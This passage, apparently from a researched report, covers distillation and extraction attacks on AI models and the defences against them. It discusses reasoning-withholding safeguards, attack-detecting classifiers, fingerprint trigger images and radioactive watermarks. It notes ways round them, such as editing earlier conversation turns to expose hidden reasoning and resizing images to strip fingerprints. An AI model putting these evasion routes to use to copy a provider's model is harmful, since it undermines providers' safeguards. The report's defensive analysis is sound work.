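If the service chose a version at random for each query, the transfer set would mix answers from several versions. This should make a copy less faithful to any single version, which makes it harder to prepare images that mislead that version. It may do little to stop someone who wants an accurate product, because mistakes that only one version makes behave much like random label errors, which a copy can average out with enough data. A copy trained on the mixture could even be more accurate than a single version.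 Honest users might also get different answers to the same picture on different days.

In separate work, researchers make images and captions hard for models to learn from. In 2024, Xinwei Liu and others slightly altered photographs and added short text to their captions, so that a model trained like CLIP learned to match the alterations to the added text instead of what the photographs showed. The method protects people who publish their own pictures and don't want others to train on them. It depends on the collector training on the published files without removing the alterations.

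The owner of a vision-language model cannot use this defense in the same way, since the attacker supplies the images and the model returns only text. The owner of an image generator is in a better position because the model returns images. Gao and colleagues' work on safeguarding image generators addresses that case.

### Withholding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI now focus on hiding their models' internal reasoning from customers who want to train on it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence suggests a cut of around 90 to 99% in the data harvested by distillers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers obtained.

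The measure therefore doesn't cover the final answers that attackers collect or show how good their copies are. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the figure rests on Anthropic's own estimates for its platform. Such estimates can include only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million tokens, all of which Anthropic noticed, and now take 25 million, of which it notices 5 million. Anthropic would report a cut of 95% when the true cut was 75%.

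According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, the company has three layers of protection:

1. Restrictions on access. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier parts of a conversation in certain models, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
2. A two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to make Claude repeat its reasoning in another form. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%.
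3. Higher costs for persistent attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

The first layer addresses changes to the earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but a customer's software sends the conversation back to Claude with each new request. An Anthropic help page explains that distillers commonly alter the earlier turns to get at the reasoning that follows. Developers who edit conversations for honest reasons can tell the service to drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then produce significantly more output, which can raise their costs.

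A false-positive rate of 0.1% can still affect many people. If it applied to 10 million honest requests, the classifier would wrongly block up to 10,000 of them, and Anthropic may charge for those. The company has also given up revenue by turning distillers away. 许 reports that the refused traffic amounted to trillions of tokens, and that Anthropic acknowledges an incentive to do nothing because distillers are paying customers.

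Withholding a model's full reasoning makes copies of it worse. In a comparison by Anthropic, models trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while models trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. An attacker with only summaries can still gain a capable programming model if the summaries account for much of the 71.8%. The same model's score before either training would show how much they contributed.

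On 20 November, OpenAI described similar measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation*: model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and enforcement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI measured this on an internal test, whereas Anthropic estimated what attackers took from its live service, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.

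If the test's rates applied to every attempt, an attacker who wanted 10,000 pieces of reasoning would now need 5 million attempts, up from about 18,500. That many attempts would be expensive and easy to notice. The real rates depend on whether attackers find methods that the test does not include. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around its full set of protections and doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

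O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an autonomous system is going wrong. For example, a company that runs an agent on its own files may want to see why the agent is about to delete one. If a provider hides the reasoning from everyone, attackers lose the training data, but honest customers also lose that warning.

These measures protect a model's reasoning about a picture but not its conclusion. Withholding the reasoning should hinder an attacker who wants worked solutions like those that trained Vision-R1. But ADA-Steal needed only finished reports from CheXagent, and Janus-4o needed only finished pictures from GPT-4o. Against attackers who need only finished outputs, a provider still depends on recognising the account, limiting queries or refusing pictures that its service has no reason to accept.

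## Can an owner prove that a model was copied?

An owner can gather strong statistical evidence that another model descends from its own, but the right test depends on what the other developer took. A model made by altering the original's weights still contains most of them, but one trained only on the original's answers may share none, so any trace has to survive in its behaviour. Researchers designed most fingerprints for vision-language models to detect models with altered weights, whereas extraction produces models trained on answers. These tests work after the copying is over, unlike detectors that monitor queries as they arrive.

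*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), describes two ways owners lose control of a model's weights. The weights may leak, as in January 2024, when someone put an early-access model from the French company Mistral on a public website. Mistral's chief executive traced the leak to an employee of a business partner. The owner may also publish the weights under a licence that someone then ignores. In 2024, the makers of the vision-language model Llama3-V released it without properly crediting the Chinese model it was derived from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They admitted this and withdrew Llama3-V after outsiders examined it.

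An owner who can inspect a suspect model's weights has to distinguish copies from models that merely share a public component. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, for example, both contain the language model Qwen2. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that fingerprints designed for text models can misidentify such models as copies. Their method, AttnPrint, measures how strongly each layer connects the words of a prompt to the parts of an image. Training on images and text shapes these connections, so they differ even between models with the same language component.

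The same researchers designed a second method, DistillTrace, for copies trained on a model's answers. Such a copy tends to write answers to which the original model assigns high probability. Many models give similar answers to easy questions, so the owner also compares the suspect with reference models. Huang and colleagues report that the method provides evidence of distillation. It is one of the few tests built for extracted vision-language models.

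### Trigger images

*Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents PLA, a fingerprint that lets an owner test a suspect model through questions alone. The owner picks a question and answer that ordinary training data would not contain, such as "Detecting copyright." and "ICLR Conference.", then makes small changes to a photograph until their own model gives that answer.

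An image tuned this way tends to work only on the exact weights used to make it. On fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, such images produced the set answer only 2% to 3% of the time. PLA makes the images more durable by also changing a temporary version of the model, so that it resists giving the answer. For an image $x'$, temporary weights $\theta'$, question $q$ and set answer $a$, the problem is

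$$\min_{x'} \max_{\theta'} \; L\big(F_{\theta'}(x', q),\, a\big)$$

Each step changes the image to make the answer more likely and changes the weights to make it less likely. An image that still produces the answer despite these weight changes should be more likely to work after someone fine-tunes the model.

The researchers made 1,000 triggers from 200 photographs and five question-and-answer pairs, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on six data sets. The triggers produced the intended answer 55% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning and 52% after full fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning, the rate was 72% for "Please stop." with the answer "I'm playing games", but 40% for "Describe the image." with "I won't tell". The researchers suggest that models are easier to steer with the first prompt because their training included few requests like it.

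A match rate near 50% in fine-tuned descendants is enough to show copying if unrelated models almost never match. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) later tested PLA triggers made for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on four other models. One gave the preset answer to 1 trigger in 200, and the others never did. At that rate, an unrelated model would match 0.1 of 20 triggers on average, while a fine-tuned descendant would match about ten. If the triggers were independent, the unrelated model would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of matching five or more.

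PLA's published tests cover models with altered weights, but not copies trained on another model's answers. Some triggers might still work on an extracted copy, since images made to mislead one model sometimes mislead another, and ADA-Steal depended on this. But that possibility also weakens the evidence, because if the owner built its model on a public one, the triggers might work on an unrelated party's model with the same base. The owner would need to test the triggers on other models built from that base before accusing anyone.

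### Fingerprints that look ordinary

Zhao and colleagues found that someone running a stolen model could recognise and suppress earlier fingerprints. SIF, which they published in April 2026, therefore uses normal requests and answers that describe the picture. It hides the evidence in the choice of words:

1. The owner chooses a photograph and an ordinary request. A secret key selects half of the model's vocabulary, and the owner raises the raw scores of those tokens so that the model's answer contains more of them.
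2. The owner slightly alters the photograph until the unmodified model writes a similarly marked answer without this help.
3. While altering the photograph, the owner disturbs the model's internal vectors in the direction that most weakens the mark. This prepares the fingerprint for later changes to the weights.
4. To test a suspect, the owner sends the altered photograph and counts the marked tokens in the answer.

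Two losses guide the second step. One keeps the answer close to the marked answer from the first step, and the other rewards marked tokens:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \sum_{v \in G_t} p\,(v \mid x', q, y_{<t})$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of marked tokens at position $t$, and $p$ covers only the 50 most likely tokens. The loss is 0.69 if the marked tokens have a combined probability of 0.5 at every position, and 0.22 if that probability is 0.8.

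The owner then measures how far the count exceeds what chance would give. If $G$ of the $T$ tokens are marked and the secret list covers a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

For an answer of 100 tokens with 70 marked, $z = (70-50)/5 = 4$. SIF counts a match when the score exceeds the scores of all of several unrelated models on the same query.

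The researchers rounded the weights of two models to fewer bits, a common way to save memory, and also tested fine-tuned versions. The table shows the share of queries that matched.

| Change to the weights | LLaVA-1.5, PLA | LLaVA-1.5, SIF | Qwen2.5-VL, PLA | Qwen2.5-VL, SIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 8 bits | 79% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 40% | 49% | 76% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 37% | 49% | 24% | 45% |
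| Fine-tuned on text in images | 25% | 59% | 35% | 43% |
| Fine-tuned on paintings | 49% | 67% | 32% | 47% |
| Public version for general instructions (LlavaMix) | 0% | 31% | – | – |
| Public version for operating software (GUI-Actor) | – | – | 14% | 72% |

SIF survived changes to the answer better than changes to the image. On LLaVA-1.5, it matched 78% of queries after another program paraphrased the answers, but only 18% after JPEG compression of the image and 23% after resizing. PLA matched none after either image change. Many services resize every picture, so the operator of a stolen model could remove most of the fingerprint without knowing it was there.

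Zhao and colleagues report no matches on unrelated models, but their thresholds guarantee this result for the models used to set them. If the owner sets each threshold with $K$ unrelated models, a new unrelated model that behaves like them has a $1/(K+1)$ chance of scoring highest on any one query. With four models, it would match about 20% of queries, which is close to the 31% for LlavaMix. The owner should therefore compare the suspect with unrelated models that were not used to set the thresholds.

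SIF's tests also cover only altered weights. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to identify copies of text-only models. The owner trains the model to watermark its answers on one subject or in one language, such as French. With 1,000 queries, the researchers detected the watermark in every test, including after fine-tuning. But the owner has to add this fingerprint before releasing the model, whereas PLA and SIF also work for models already released.

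### Text watermarks that a copy inherits

A watermark in the victim's answers is better suited to detecting extraction, because the attacker trains on those answers and the copy can learn a weaker form of the victim's preference for marked tokens. Researchers call such a watermark *radioactive*.

Suppose an owner collects 10,000 tokens from a suspect model, and 5,150 of them are on the secret lists, where chance would give 5,000. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50$, so $z = 150/50 = 3$. An unmarked model would score at least this high about once in 740 tests. A mark this faint takes a lot of text to detect. The same share of marked tokens would give $z = 0.95$ in a sample of 1,000 tokens, which chance could easily produce, and $z = 9.5$ in a sample of 100,000.

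Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that language models inherit such marks. They had Llama-2 write 100,000 marked instructions and answers, then trained the older Llama-1 on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The results depended on what the owner could see. In the table, the *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this strong if the suspect model had never trained on marked text.

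| Access to the suspect | Does the owner know which answers the suspect's developer collected? | Share of marked training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | yes | 1% | below $10^{-30}$ |
| Answers only | yes | 1% | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Full model | no | 5% | below $10^{-5}$ |
| Answers only | no | 10% | below $10^{-5}$ |

An owner usually has only the suspect model's answers and doesn't know which of its own model's answers the suspect's developer collected. The tests that used only the suspect's answers scored 600,000 tokens, which Sander and colleagues equate to about 10,000 queries.

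Counting repeated text as new evidence can produce a false accusation. The formula treats every token as separate evidence, but models repeat phrases and copy marked phrases from the owner's prompts. When Sander and colleagues counted these repetitions, the average p-value for models that had never trained on marked text was below $10^{-30}$. Counting each combination of tokens once and ignoring those already in the prompt raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a newer watermark, also warns about copying from prompts.

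Later work makes the marks easier for a copy to inherit or for an owner to detect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling. Instead of favouring tokens that will harm a copy, they favour tokens that will teach it to use marked tokens. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, and the teacher was no less accurate than with an ordinary watermark. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), who study rewritten reasoning in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report detecting watermarks in copies with essentially no false alarms.

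The strongest recent results come from Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*. Their test asks how a small, unmarked model would have to change to produce the suspect's answers. It compares that change with the changes needed to produce the owner's marked answers, after removing what unmarked models also have in common. The owner repeats the comparison with $M$ decoy keys that never marked any public text. If $S(k)$ is the similarity for key $k$ and $k^*$ is the real key, then

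$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S(k_j) \ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}$$

With 999 decoy keys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which the owner gets only if the real key ranks first. Chang and colleagues compared this test with the method of Sander and colleagues on 1,200 models that had learned mathematical reasoning from watermarked text. At a threshold of 0.001, the test identified 79% of copies when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the method of Sander and colleagues.

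A negative test result doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that attackers can keep their model from inheriting a text watermark. The owner also has to test the model on the right material. In one experiment, Sander and colleagues trained a model on watermarked English text and found much weaker evidence of the watermark when they tested it in other languages.

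These experiments used text-only models. A vision-language model that answers in text could carry the same kind of watermark, but some answers leave little room for it. The 1,500 reports in the ADA-Steal attack, at perhaps 60 tokens each, would contain 90,000 tokens, compared with 14 million in the training sets of Sander and colleagues. A watermark also depends on choices between words, and the standard phrases in radiology reports limit those choices.

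Providers have started to use these watermarks. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Anthropic's watermarks cannot show whether anyone trained on the exchanges that it reported in February.

### Watermarks in images and embeddings

The owner of an image generator can mark its pictures, but many existing marks don't carry over to a model trained on those pictures. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues tested three watermarks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025). A detector found each mark in all of the generator's own pictures. After the researchers trained another Stable Diffusion model on those pictures, the detector found the marks in only 1% of the new model's output, which is the rate of false alarms. They attribute the loss to adding and removing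 noise in the model's compressed image space.

Watermarking was more successful with generators that, like Janus-Pro, build a picture from tokens. A watermark called WIAR makes a generator favour tokens from a secret list. It was detectable in 90% to 97% of pictures from the original generators and in 29% to 38% of pictures from the copies. Part of the watermark is lost because converting a finished picture back into tokens doesn't recover the exact original sequence. For one family of generators, only about 65% of the tokens matched.

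*BitMark* (2025) reduces this problem by marking the individual bits that make up each token. In the generator Infinity-2B, 77.4% of bits survived conversion to a picture and back, compared with 2.4% of whole tokens. After training on 1,000 marked pictures, another Infinity-2B produced the mark in 99.7% of its pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced it in 98.9%, so a mark can survive training in a compressed image space.

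Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, developed a durable mark for diffusion models themselves. SERUM mixes a fixed secret pattern $A$ into the random noise $\eta$ from which each picture starts:

$$\eta' = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta + \sqrt{\alpha}\;A$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mark. The researchers then train a small detector to recognise the pattern's effect on finished pictures. The detector found the mark in 52% to 97% of the pictures from models trained on marked images, depending on the training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

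Even the lower detection rates can be persuasive when many pictures are tested. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag, on average, one of 100 pictures from a generator that isn't a copy, and about 36 of 100 from a copy with a typical WIAR result. Treating this difference as strong evidence assumes that false alarms are independent. If a generator that isn't a copy has a style that happens to resemble the mark, the test could make the same mistake repeatedly.

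Companies that sell embeddings have to mark the vectors instead. VLPMarker, which Yuanmin Tang and others proposed in 2023 for models like CLIP, uses an orthogonal transformation $W$, which rotates or reflects the whole space of vectors. For an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$,

$$(Wu) \cdot (Wv) = u \cdot v$$

The transformation leaves every comparison between a picture and a caption unchanged, so it does not harm honest customers. A copy trained to reproduce the vectors, as in StolenEncoder, would learn the transformed ones. To test a suspect model, the owner examines its responses to secret trigger inputs and the overall distribution of its vectors. This method addresses extraction directly, but it works only if the suspect service returns its vectors.

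### What a positive test can establish

An inherited watermark shows that a model was trained on marked material, but not that its developer queried the owner's service. The developer may have hired people to write answers, and some of them may have used a chatbot. Other people may have posted marked text on the web or published it in a data set, as researchers did with GPT-4o's pictures in ShareGPT-4o-Image. The watermark can be detectable even when marked text makes up only 5% of the training data, so a developer could realistically have picked it up without meaning to copy the model.

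A strong signal can reflect intensive training instead of a large amount of marked text, so its strength doesn't settle the question either. When Sander and colleagues trained a model on the same marked data with a learning rate ten times as high, the p-value fell from about 10⁻³² to about 10⁻⁵⁸.

Giving each customer a different mark would narrow down the source. SERUM can give each user a different combination of patterns, and *HMARK* (2025) describes a watermark for diffusion models that can carry identifying information through training. If a suspect's pictures contain one customer's mark, they probably derive from that customer's pictures, though the customer may have published them for anyone to download.

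A dishonest or careless accuser can also produce misleading evidence. An owner who tried 740 keys on an innocent model would expect one of them to give a score of 3 or more. An accuser who has a rival's public weights could tune trigger images on both models and then present the rival's answers as proof of copying. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that a model can learn to write text with another model's watermark, so text with the owner's watermark may be forged.

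A trusted third party could prevent some of these problems. The owner would register the key or trigger images before the dispute, and the third party would choose the test questions and run the same test on unrelated models. The third party could also keep the key secret, which would be impossible if the owner had to publish the evidence. Chang and colleagues allow for an authorised third party to run their test. If that party could inspect the suspect model's weights, it could also use the more sensitive tests that need full access.

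Zhao and colleagues describe SIF as a first screening tool that is not enough for legal proof, and recommend looking for training logs, data set records and computing bills. If the copy was trained on the model's answers, the owner's account records could also show who collected them. Proof of copying would not settle whether the developer broke an enforceable agreement. Gloaguen and colleagues note that no precedent has established whether the licences on published models are enforceable.
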